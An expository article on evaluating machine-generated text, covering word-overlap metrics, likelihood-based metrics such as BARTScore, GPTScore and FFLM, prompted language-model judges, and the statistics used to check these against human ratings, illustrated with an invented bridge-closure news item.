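# Evaluating generated text with language models: probability metrics, prompted judges, trained judges and shared work with people

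## Generated text, quality criteria and how a scoring method is checked

Natural language generation (NLG) is the branch of computing concerned with programs that write text, such as summaries of articles, translations, replies in a conversation and answers to questions. Developers need to know how good the output is, but this is hard to judge because many different outputs can be acceptable. An article, for example, has many acceptable summaries. People can rate the outputs, but this is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models, the same kind of program that wrote the text, to do the rating.

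The *candidate text* is the text being evaluated. The *source* is the material the program worked from, such as an article it summarized. A *reference* is an example of a good answer, usually written by a person, and a *criterion* is the quality being judged. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (the sentences build on one another), consistency (the source supports every statement), fluency (each sentence is well formed) and relevance (the summary picks out the important content).

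A text can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Take an invented news item as the source:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for six months from 3 March. Engineers had found rust in two of its eight supports. The repairs will cost £1.2 million, and buses will take Station Road until the bridge reopens.

Suppose that four programs summarise it and that people rate the summaries for consistency.

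| Summary | Text | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close for six months from 3 March while workers repair two rusty supports. | 5 |
| B | Harwick will close its Mill Street bridge for six months because the supports have rusted. | 4 |
| C | The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close for six weeks from 3 March while workers repair two rusty supports. | 2 |
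| D | Harwick's Mill Street bridge has collapsed, and the council will spend £12 million on a new one. | 1 |

B loses a point because it suggests that all the supports have rusted. C differs from A by one word, which is false. D includes an invented collapse and overstates the cost by a factor of ten. All four are in good English, so fluency cannot distinguish them.

### Counting shared words

For about two decades the usual automatic method was to count the words that a candidate text shares with a reference. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed this for translation. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and asks what fraction of the candidate's n-grams also occur in a reference. Each match counts only as often as the n-gram occurs in a reference, so a candidate that repeats "the" seven times scores 2/7 and not 7/7 against a reference containing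 "the" twice. The method takes these fractions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, for runs of one to four words, and combines them in a geometric mean:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

$BP$ penalizes short output. It equals 1 when the candidate text is at least as long as the reference and falls below 1 as the candidate gets shorter. ROUGE, the counterpart for summaries, counts the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones (*ROUGE*, 2004). It emphasizes recall, meaning how much of the reference appears in the candidate text.

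Metrics based on word overlap can score a false sentence above a correct paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The bridge will close for six months". The candidate "The crossing will shut for half a year" means the same thing, but it shares only "the", "will" and "for" with the reference and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is 0. The candidate "The bridge will close for six weeks" is false, but it matches 6 of 7 single words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of 0.81. Simple word recall also ranks the false sentence higher, at 6/7 against 3/7 for the true one.

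Papineni and colleagues noted that BLEU would heavily penalise the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every reference had "economy of East Asia". They argued that BLEU only needs to match human judgement on average over a whole test set, where differences of wording should cancel out between systems. In their own test, BLEU ranked two human translators and three commercial systems in the same order as human judges did. But even good translations scored low. One human translator got 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

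Reiter (2026) recounts in *NLG Evaluation* that by 2010 BLEU was the norm in translation papers and ROUGE in summarisation papers. Doubts about these metrics were common but had little effect. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that the numbers meant little but kept reporting them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants.

Better models have since made comparison with a reference even less reliable. If a program writes better than the person who wrote the reference, closeness to the reference is the wrong target. This had already begun to happen when Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate the reference summaries of a standard news dataset alongside model outputs. The references averaged 3.26 for coherence and 4.47 for consistency, while Pegasus, a summarisation model of the time, averaged 4.16 and 4.91. Many of the references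 were bullet points run together, and some contained links or teasers for other articles.

### Four ways of using a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The bridge will close for six", it might give "months" 0.6 and "weeks" 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Prompting* a model means giving it instructions and material as text and letting it continue. *Fine-tuning* means training it further on examples of a particular task, which changes the model itself.

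*LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for evaluating text with language models into four families. It covers about a hundred works up to June 2024, and later methods still fit its scheme.

An *LLM-derived metric* is a score that an evaluator computes from a large language model's (LLM's) token probabilities or from its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. The evaluator doesn't prompt the model to judge the text, but does need access to the probabilities or embeddings, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold.

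With a *prompted judge*, the evaluator describes the task and the criterion much as they would for a human rater, and the model replies with a score, a preference or an explanation. This requires no training data, but the model must be capable enough to follow the instructions. If the model is proprietary, the evaluator may be unable to reproduce the result later.

A *fine-tuned judge* is usually a smaller, openly available model trained further on example evaluations. Most of those in the survey have under 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they need little computing power to run. Training them, however, requires labelled examples, which come from human raters or, more often, from a stronger model such as GPT-4.

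In the last family, people and models share the work. For example, people may write the checklist that a model applies or review the scores it gives. This takes people's time, which the other three families are meant to save.

The categories overlap. A fine-tuned judge still receives a prompt in use, and an evaluator can read token probabilities from a prompted judge. But the four needs are real constraints, and they often determine the choice of method before accuracy is considered.

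### What researchers now use

Two large surveys from 2026 both found growing use of model judges, but they differ on how common these judges are and whether human evaluation has declined. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, while automatic metrics stayed at about 95%. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, examined 24,291 papers from 1952 to 2025. They found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of papers every year since 2018, with no significant trend over the past decade. They counted 19 papers with model judges in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Their other figures imply that the 2025 count is between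 12% and 15% of that year's papers, compared with 46% in the first survey.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two groups searched the papers. Yang and colleagues had three language models read the full text of each paper and answer yes-or-no questions about it, took the majority answer, and had a fourth model verify the result. Against 110 papers that people had annotated, this procedure missed almost nothing but raised false alarms. Its "yes" answers were right 84% of the time for model judges and 75% for human evaluation. Schmidtová and colleagues searched for fixed keyword patterns, tuned to avoid false alarms, and describe their counts as a conservative lower bound. The two collections also differ. Yang and colleagues kept to thirty open-ended tasks and left out those, such as writing code, where running the output shows whether it is right. Schmidtová and colleagues included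 code generation, and their sample lost most workshops and small venues after 2022. Workshop papers report human evaluation less often, so this change may hide a small decline in its use.

The two studies agree more closely on human evaluation than their headlines suggest. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for task, venue and the use of model judges, papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely as those from 2020 to include human evaluation, a modest drop at the edge of statistical significance (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.00). Papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, which suggests that model judges are not simply replacing people. A third count, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), finds that the share of papers with human evaluation has held at around 20% overall but has fallen among papers on long-form text. None of these studies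 disputes that the use of model judges has grown, though few papers check the judge against people on the same texts.

### Comparing scores with people's ratings

Checking an evaluation method is called meta-evaluation. Researchers usually collect texts that people have already rated, score them with the method, and measure how well the two sets of scores match. There are several ways to measure the match, and they can give quite different impressions of the same method.

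*Pearson correlation* measures how close the relation between two sets of scores is to a straight line. For method scores $x_i$ and human scores $z_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) puts it, so only the order counts. Both run from −1 to 1. When there are no ties, Spearman reduces to a short formula, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ and $n$ is the number of texts:

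$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a method scores the Harwick summaries A to D as 5, 2, 4 and 1. It has swapped B and C, which is an easy mistake for a method that rewards detail or similarity to the source. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The Pearson correlation on the same scores is 0.6.

A Spearman correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when there are only four texts. Of the 24 possible orders, one is perfect and three others contain a single swap of neighbours, so a random order reaches 0.8 or better one time in six. The method's one mistake is also serious, because it ranked a summary with a false closing time above a summary without this error.

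*Accuracy on pairs* shows this more clearly. Four texts make six pairs, and the method orders five of them, or 83%, as people do. (*Kendall's tau*, a third correlation coefficient, uses the same count. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives 4/6, or 0.67.) An evaluator who cares mainly about factual errors can restrict the test further. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes one design in which people label summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and the method gets a pair right if it scores the faithful summary higher than the unfaithful one. If only A and B count as faithful, four pairs contain one text of each kind, and the method gets three of them right.

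Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A strict judge might give A to D scores of 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Both correlations with the human ratings would be a perfect 1, even though the judge's scores average a full point lower. With a pass mark of 3, people would pass A and B, but the judge would pass only A. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlation for the ordering, mean absolute error for the distance from the human scores, and a separate measure of agreement on who passes.

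That separate measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The strict judge agrees with people on three of the four pass/fail labels. Chance alone would give agreement on half, so kappa is 0.5. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent, a judge that calls every summary consistent agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared the labels of three model judges with one another and found high percentage agreement but low kappa in one category, because the labels were unbalanced. For graded scores, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws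 in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement more than a difference of one step.

None of these numbers has a fixed pass mark, because people disagree with one another too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first screens judges by correlation, then compares their kappa with the 0.801 that its human raters reach among themselves. Human agreement is often lower than that. When three experts rated the summaries that Fabbri and colleagues collected, their Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters) was initially 0.41. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their disagreements, but they could see each other's scores by then, so part of the gain may reflect convergence rather than accuracy. Crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries barely correlated with the experts' ratings. A judge may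 therefore agree with one group of human raters and not another.

### Within one source, across a dataset, between systems

Researchers must also choose which scores to group together when computing the correlation, and they often don't report this choice. Suppose $N$ systems each summarise the same $M$ articles. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish four groupings in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*.

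- *Input level*: for each article, correlate the scores of its $N$ summaries, then average over the articles. This tests whether a method can pick the better summary of a given source.
- *Global level*: pool all $N \times M$ summaries and compute one correlation. A score now has to mean the same thing from one article to the next.
- *System level*: average each system's scores over all articles, then correlate the $N$ averages. This tests whether a method can rank systems.
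- *Item level*: for each system, correlate the scores of its $M$ summaries, then average over the systems.

The results can have opposite signs. Suppose two systems each summarise two articles. People rate the summaries of the first article 5 and 4, and those of the second 2 and 1. A judge gives 3 and 2, then 5 and 4. It orders the summaries within each article and the two systems overall as people do, so the input-level and system-level correlations are both 1. Across all four summaries pooled together, however, the Spearman correlation is −0.6, because the judge gives higher scores to the summaries of the second article, which people rated lower. This judge could help someone choose between two summaries of one article, but not flag every summary below a fixed score.

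On real data the effect is milder but still changes which method ranks first. The 2024 study combined four groupings with three coefficients to get twelve measures and applied them to 32 evaluation methods on the *SummEval* data. No two measures ranked the methods the same way, and changing the grouping mattered more than changing the coefficient. Across six datasets, Pearson correlation at the global level was the best at telling two methods apart and gave the most stable rankings. System-level grouping was the worst, as expected when a dataset has at most 16 systems. Small differences at the system level therefore deserve less trust, but this hardly justifies reporting global correlations when the aim is to choose a system. A model judge that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 5 also gives many texts the same score, and some measures are more sensitive to such ties than others. System-level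 grouping and Kendall's tau were the least affected by how fine the scale was.

System-level figures also depend on which systems are in the sample. A metric can easily rank a very good system above a very bad one, and a few such pairs can raise the correlation. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small margins common in practice. On those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near 0.

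Even with every system included, the older metrics performed unevenly. Fabbri and colleagues computed system-level Kendall correlations with expert ratings. ROUGE-L, a common variant based on the longest shared word sequence, had correlations of 0.07 for coherence and 0.15 for consistency. Summary length alone had a correlation of 0.43 for consistency, and ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word runs, had one of 0.71. They suggest that ROUGE-3 did well because most of the models they tested copied heavily from the article, so long matching runs coincided with factual accuracy. This would no longer hold for a model that rewrites more freely.

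## Scoring a text by how probable a language model finds it

Because word overlap misses paraphrases, the first metrics built on language models compared embeddings instead of spellings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses BERT, a language model that gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. The metric matches each token of the candidate text to the most similar token of the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. Matching each reference token to the candidate in the same way gives recall, and the final score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. The word "crossing" can therefore earn partial credit when the reference has "bridge". On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore matched human judgement more closely than earlier metrics did, but it still depends on having a good reference.

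Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, argued that this approach wastes part of the model. Language models learn by predicting text, yet BERTScore takes their embeddings and ignores the layer that makes the predictions. Their alternative was to ask how probable the candidate text is as the model's own output. They used BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, and added up the log-probabilities of the output tokens. The choice of input and output determines what the score measures:

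- *Source to candidate*: how likely the candidate text is, given the source. Yuan and colleagues used this for factual consistency, fluency and coherence.
- *Reference to candidate*: a form of precision.
- *Candidate to reference*: a form of recall, which is high when the candidate text covers what the reference contains.
- *Both of the last two, averaged*: overall overlap in meaning.

BARTScore did best in 16 of 22 test settings. One test had 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. After fine-tuning on news summaries, BARTScore gave the correct sentence the higher score in 83.6% of pairs, compared with 83.9% accuracy for people.

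### GPTScore and the choice of criterion

BARTScore has no direct way to specify a criterion such as "interesting". Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, added one by putting an instruction before the text:

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d,a,S),\, \theta\big)$$

The candidate text $h$ has $m$ tokens, $h_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_{<t}$ is everything before it. The prompt template $T$ combines a task description $d$, a criterion definition $a$ and the supporting text $S$, which is the source or a reference. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $w_t$ is the weight of token $h_t$. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so a score closer to zero is better.

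To score a summary for fluency, the evaluator gives the model a request for a fluent and grammatical summary, then the article, then the candidate summary. The model writes nothing. The evaluator just reads off the probability of each token in the candidate summary. (Asking a model for a rating and reading the probabilities of the possible ratings is a different technique, and a form of prompting.)

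Conditioning on the source requires no human-written reference and suits criteria such as consistency. Conditioning on a reference suits coverage, but the score then depends again on having a good reference. Fu and colleagues mostly conditioned the metric on whatever the human raters had compared the text with, such as its source.

*GPTScore: Evaluate as You Desire* tested 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, on 37 datasets and 22 criteria. Adding an instruction to the prompt improved agreement with human ratings only slightly on *SummEval*. The average Spearman correlation (multiplied by 100) rose from 38.0 to 40.2 for coherence, from 40.4 to 41.4 for consistency and from 35.8 to 37.2 for fluency. The probability of the summary given the article, with no instruction, already produced most of the agreement. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes helped more. For the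 fluency of translations, the average rose from 10.2 to 11.1 with an instruction and to 16.0 with both an instruction and examples.

The wording of the criterion can matter a good deal. When one model scored dialogue replies for being "interesting", the correlation between its scores and people's ratings was 30.8. It rose to 48.6 when the definition also included being specific and engaging. The longer definition is useful in practice, but the increase casts some doubt on whether the score measures only how interesting a reply is. People's ratings of these qualities tend to go together, so the longer definition may have come closer to their general impression.

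More surprisingly, text-davinci-003 did worse than text-davinci-001 on FED, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots. Both are versions of GPT-3 of the same size, but text-davinci-003 is the later one, and OpenAI had tuned it on human feedback. The average correlation for whole dialogues was 54.3 with the earlier model and 13.5 with the later one. For single turns, the figures were 38.3 and 32.8. (The paper's text gives the 40.8-point gap for single turns and the 5.5-point gap for whole dialogues, but its results table shows the reverse.) On summarisation, the later model was the better scorer. Fu and colleagues leave the cause open. Tuning on feedback may change which replies a model would itself write, and so make its probabilities a poorer guide to other acceptable replies. These results mean that an evaluator can't assume a model that writes better will also score better.

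### Sums, means and the length of a text

Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally. Setting every $w_t$ to 1 gives the sum of the log-probabilities and setting it to $1/m$ gives their mean, and these two scores can rank the same texts in opposite orders.

If each word counts as one token, summary A from the Harwick example can be shortened to "Mill Street bridge will close for six months from March", which is true and has 10 tokens. Summary D can be shortened to "Mill Street bridge has collapsed", which is false and has 5. Suppose that the average log-probability per token is −1.2 for A and −1.6 for D.

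| | Tokens | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 10 | −1.2 | −12 |
| D (false) | 5 | −1.6 | −8 |

D has the higher sum, and as a whole text it is about 55 times as probable as A. D's individual tokens are less probable, but A has more tokens, and each extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1. A has the higher mean, since its typical token has a probability of about 0.30, against 0.20 for D.

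For this reason many implementations use the mean. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022), for example, writes BARTScore as an average over tokens. But the mean dilutes a single serious error. If one false word lowers the total log-probability by 4, the mean falls by 0.8 in a 5-token summary and by 0.2 in a 20-token one. Padding a text with predictable words also raises its mean. Yuan and colleagues tried giving more weight to rarer words and ignoring very common ones, among other schemes, but none did better than equal weights.

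### Measuring a change in probability

A token can be improbable because it is false or merely because it is an unusual choice of word. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three words that might appear in a summary of the Harwick article:

| Word | Without the article | With the article | Log-probability with the article | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "months" (true) | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.41 |
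| "weeks" (false) | 0.3 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −2.71 |
| "crossing" (true, for "bridge") | 0.002 | 0.01 | −4.61 | +1.61 |

"Crossing" has a lower probability given the article than the false "weeks". The change in probability when the article is added ranks them correctly, because "crossing" becomes more likely and "weeks" less likely.

FFLM, a metric for factual consistency, builds on this idea. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, combine three comparisons. The first asks whether the source $X$ makes the summary $Y$ more likely:

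$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{p(y_i \mid X)}\big[\log p(y_i \mid X) - \log p(y_i)\big]$$

Each probability also depends on the summary's earlier tokens, which the formula omits for brevity. The second comparison, $\Delta_2$, reverses the roles and measures whether the summary makes the source more likely. For the third, $\Delta_3$, the evaluator puts a copy of the summary in front of the source and measures the summary's probability again. The copy adds little if the source already supports the summary, but if the source contradicts it, the copy raises the probability sharply and the score falls. When rating summaries, Jia and colleagues set the total to $0.25\,\Delta_1 + 0.25\,\Delta_2 + 0.5\,\Delta_3$.

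On one set of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the third comparison alone reached a Spearman correlation of 54.6 with human ratings, close to the 56.0 for all three together. The first comparison, whether the source makes the summary more likely, is the most intuitive, but it was a fairly weak test alone, with a correlation of 26.4. It contributed more on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that reword the article heavily.

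With a 7-billion-parameter model, FFLM detected inconsistent summaries better than a prompted ChatGPT on five of six datasets. Its advantage over prompting the same small models was much larger. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, prompting LLaMA-7B for a verdict gave a correlation of −0.2, and prompting Vicuna-7B, a version tuned to follow instructions, gave 17.4. FFLM got 56.0 and 56.7 from the same two models. The probabilities from small models of 2023 evidently contained information about consistency that was missing from their prompted answers. Small models now follow instructions much better, so the gap may well have narrowed.

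DeltaScore changes the candidate text instead of the context. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaScore*, damage a story $s$ on purpose to make a worse version $s'$, and measure how far its likelihood falls given the title or opening $c$:

$$\text{DeltaScore}(s) = \log p(s \mid c) - \log p(s' \mid c)$$

Both terms are averages per token. Xie and colleagues reasoned that damage hurts a good story more than a bad one, as a typo stands out more in clean prose. They matched each kind of damage to a criterion: adding typos to test fluency, shuffling words or sentences to test coherence, removing relevant words to test relatedness, and reversing meanings to test logic.

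The matching did not matter much. Breaking the agreement between subjects and verbs, which should test fluency, gave a Kendall correlation of 5.5 with fluency ratings, while plain likelihood gave 17.3. Shuffling all the words worked well for nearly everything. With OPT, an open model of 66 billion parameters, shuffling raised the correlation on five-sentence stories from 30.6 to 44.2 for coherence and from 17.4 to 27.4 for fluency. Xie and colleagues suggest that shuffling corrects for length and word frequency. This is plausible because the shuffled story has the same words as the original, so subtracting its likelihood removes much of the penalty for rare words. However, the tests covered only 120 short stories and 80 longer ones.

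### Is good text probable text?

All these metrics assume that a model will give good text a higher probability than bad text. This assumption holds best when the text stays close to its source. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the fine-tuned BARTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.735 with human ratings of factual accuracy. On XSum summaries the correlation was 0.184, or 0.009 without the fine-tuning. A model can give a fluent false sentence about the same probability as a fluent true one, and can give a true sentence in new wording a lower probability than either. ROUGE-3 depended on copying in a similar way. Measuring changes in probability, as FFLM does, reduces the problem but does not remove it. FFLM's Spearman correlation fell from 56.0 on one set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries to 25.3 on the matching XSum set, where ChatGPT reached 27.0.

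Worthless text can also be highly probable. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics by damaging good texts and checking whether the scores fell. One of the metrics was *perplexity*, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, which is lower for more probable text. Under GPT-2, human-written Wikipedia paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6. Random strings made from the ten most frequent four-token sequences had a perplexity of only 4.5, because the last tokens of each sequence are easy to predict from the first. Such strings did not score well on metrics for translation and summarisation, probably because they had nothing to do with the source or reference.

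Several versions of BARTScore also failed to penalise repetition, or a "summary" that merely copied the source. The metrics often failed to penalise cutting off the end of a summary, too. With BERTScore, the cut raised precision enough to cancel the loss of recall. He et al. present these tests as a complement to measuring correlation with human judgements, not a replacement for it. BLEU passed all their translation tests but agrees with human judgements less well than the newer metrics do.

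A scoring model also tends to give better scores to text from related models. He and colleagues fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 and had each write continuations of Wikipedia passages. The original small GPT-2 gave the small model's text a lower, and therefore better, perplexity than the large model's (21.1 against 24.4). OPT, a different model, gave the large model's text a much lower perplexity than the small model's (17.2 against 24.2). Fine-tuning a scoring model can introduce a similar bias. Jia and colleagues found that probability-change metrics ranked whole systems poorly when they used a version of BART fine-tuned on news summaries. They attribute this to a preference for systems that reword the article, although systems that copy sentences are generally more faithful to it.

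Models also learn social stereotypes from their training text, and these can affect the scores. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested metrics for bias on race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status, and found significantly more in metrics built on language models than in traditional ones. The type of metric (matching embeddings, predicting a rating or computing a generation probability) affected the bias more than the choice of model did, so switching to a newer model may not fix it.

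Finally, Gao and colleagues raise the problem of access to closed models. An evaluator who can't see a model's probabilities has to use an open model or prompt the closed one for a judgment.

### Where likelihood is still in use

*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) describes a growing number of studies that score text by its probability under a large language model. Older metrics are also still in use. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes BERTScore among its metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes, and *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) lists a measure of grammar correction that uses GPT-2 perplexity.

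Likelihood has its firmest hold in research on diffusion language models, which start from a corrupted text and revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers have long compared ordinary models by the perplexity each one assigns to the same human-written text. This is a fair comparison, because the text stays fixed. For diffusion models the exact calculation is usually infeasible, so researchers reverse it: the diffusion model writes, and an ordinary model, typically GPT-2, scores the output. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why the reversed version misleads. If $G$ is the distribution of generated texts, $R$ is the scoring model and $L$ is the text length in tokens, then

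$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\big[H(G) + D_{KL}(G \,\|\, R)\big]$$

The first term, the entropy $H(G)$, measures how varied the generated texts are, so a generator can improve its score just by producing less varied text. The second term measures how far the texts depart from the scorer's predictions. A program that always outputs the single text the scorer rates most probable gets the best possible score.

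Franca and Tong built generators that had learned nothing. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order and produces the same nonsense every time. Its perplexity was 19.6, better than all but one of the twelve trained models and not far from real web text at 17.1. Three of four prompted judges ranked every such generator below every trained model. The fourth declared too many ties to be very useful. The ratings of one judge, Nemotron, had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of the trained models. Because of these results, Franca and Tong prefer judges to perplexity, but only alongside separate checks on diversity, since a judge that sees one or two texts at a time can't detect a generator that produces the same text every time.

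Two other papers avoid the problem. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes BrierLM, which needs only samples of a model's output, and no likelihoods, to measure how well the model predicts text. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) uses likelihood for multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model only has to rank a few fixed answers, and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate free text from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity and style.

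## Prompting a model to give a score

A scoring prompt combines instructions with the source and the candidate text. This one asks a model to rate the consistency of summary C from the Harwick example:

> You will read a news article and a summary of it. Rate the summary for consistency.
>
> Consistency means that the article supports every statement in the summary. Ignore style, grammar and anything the summary leaves out.
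>
> Give a whole number from 1 to 5:
> 5 = the article supports every statement
> 4 = one statement is slightly imprecise
> 3 = one minor fact is wrong
> 2 = one important fact is wrong
> 1 = several important facts are wrong, or the main event is invented
>
> Steps:
> 1. List the statements in the summary.
> 2. For each one, find the passage in the article that supports or contradicts it.
> 3. Choose the score whose description fits best.
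>
> Article: Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for six months from 3 March. Engineers had found rust in two of its eight supports. The repairs will cost £1.2 million, and buses will take Station Road until the bridge reopens.
>
> Summary: The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close for six weeks from 3 March while workers repair two rusty supports.
>
> Write your findings for each statement. On the last line write "Score:" and the number.

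A good judge would notice that "six weeks" contradicts "six months" and answer 2, as the human raters did.

### The parts of the prompt

The opening lines of the prompt state the task, and their length matters little. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested short and long versions, and one that told the model it was an expert, on two small open models in *Which is better?*. When the prompts used the guidelines written for human raters, the Kendall correlation with human ratings of summaries stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 for the smaller model and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the larger.

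The prompt defines the criterion, including what the model should check and what it should ignore, and sets the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks. Scores from 0 to 5 were closest to people's scores, and scores from 0 to 10 were consistently the furthest away. The comparison covered how high or low the scores were as well as their order, so it matters most to someone who wants to set a pass mark.

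A person or the model itself can write the evaluation steps. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had the model write its own steps from the task and criterion, then added them to the prompt for every text. With GPT-4, this raised the average Spearman correlation on *SummEval* only from 0.500 to 0.514. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tried the same procedure with ChatGPT and found that it helped on three of the four *SummEval* criteria but hurt on fluency. They point out that the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

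A model judging whether a text is consistent with its source needs to see that source. A reference text is optional, and it can steer the judge towards one way of writing. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), showing the judge a human-written story for comparison raised or lowered the correlation with human ratings, depending on whether the researchers correlated scores overall or by system.

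An evaluator can also include examples that people have already rated. This prompt has none, and in the 2023 and 2024 experiments examples usually made the results worse. One example per prompt lowered the Kendall correlation of Kim and colleagues' larger model from 0.447 to between 0.369 and 0.413, and showing a top-rated example raised the scores it gave. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found an average Pearson correlation of 0.52 for GPT-3.5 with no examples, 0.37 with one and 0.49 with five. Newer models may well make better use of examples, so adding them is worth testing again.

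The last part of the prompt sets the output format, which can be difficult to get right. In *PrExMe!*, Leiter and Eger (2024) ran 720 prompt templates on seven open models and could not extract a score from 12.7% of the answers in their first round.

### Reading out the score

The simplest read-out is the printed number, but models tend to print the same few numbers again and again. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, such as 3, often dominates, and that models give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts then tie. G-Eval's remedy is an expected score, which multiplies each possible score $s_i$ by the probability the model gives it and adds up the results:

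$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge gives one summary probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.3 for the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5. The expected score is $0.1 + 0.45 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.05$. For another summary, it gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the scores 3 and 4, so the expected score is $1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6$. If the judge printed only the most likely score, both summaries would get a 4.

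If the model's owner hides the probabilities, the evaluator can ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model answers, and average the scores. For the first summary, the expected result of 20 answers is one 2, three 3s, ten 4s and six 5s, which again average 4.05. Real samples vary, so an average of 20 answers would typically be off by about 0.18. Liu and colleagues had to use this method for GPT-4.

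A third option is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the summary consistent with the article?", and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this an implicit score, and a number the model writes out an explicit score, in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*. They could see only the five most probable tokens, so they computed the implicit score as the larger of $p(\text{yes})$ and $1 - p(\text{no})$. Because $p(\text{yes})$ and $p(\text{no})$ can't add up to more than 1, this always equals $1 - p(\text{no})$, and any probability on an unrelated word counts towards the score.

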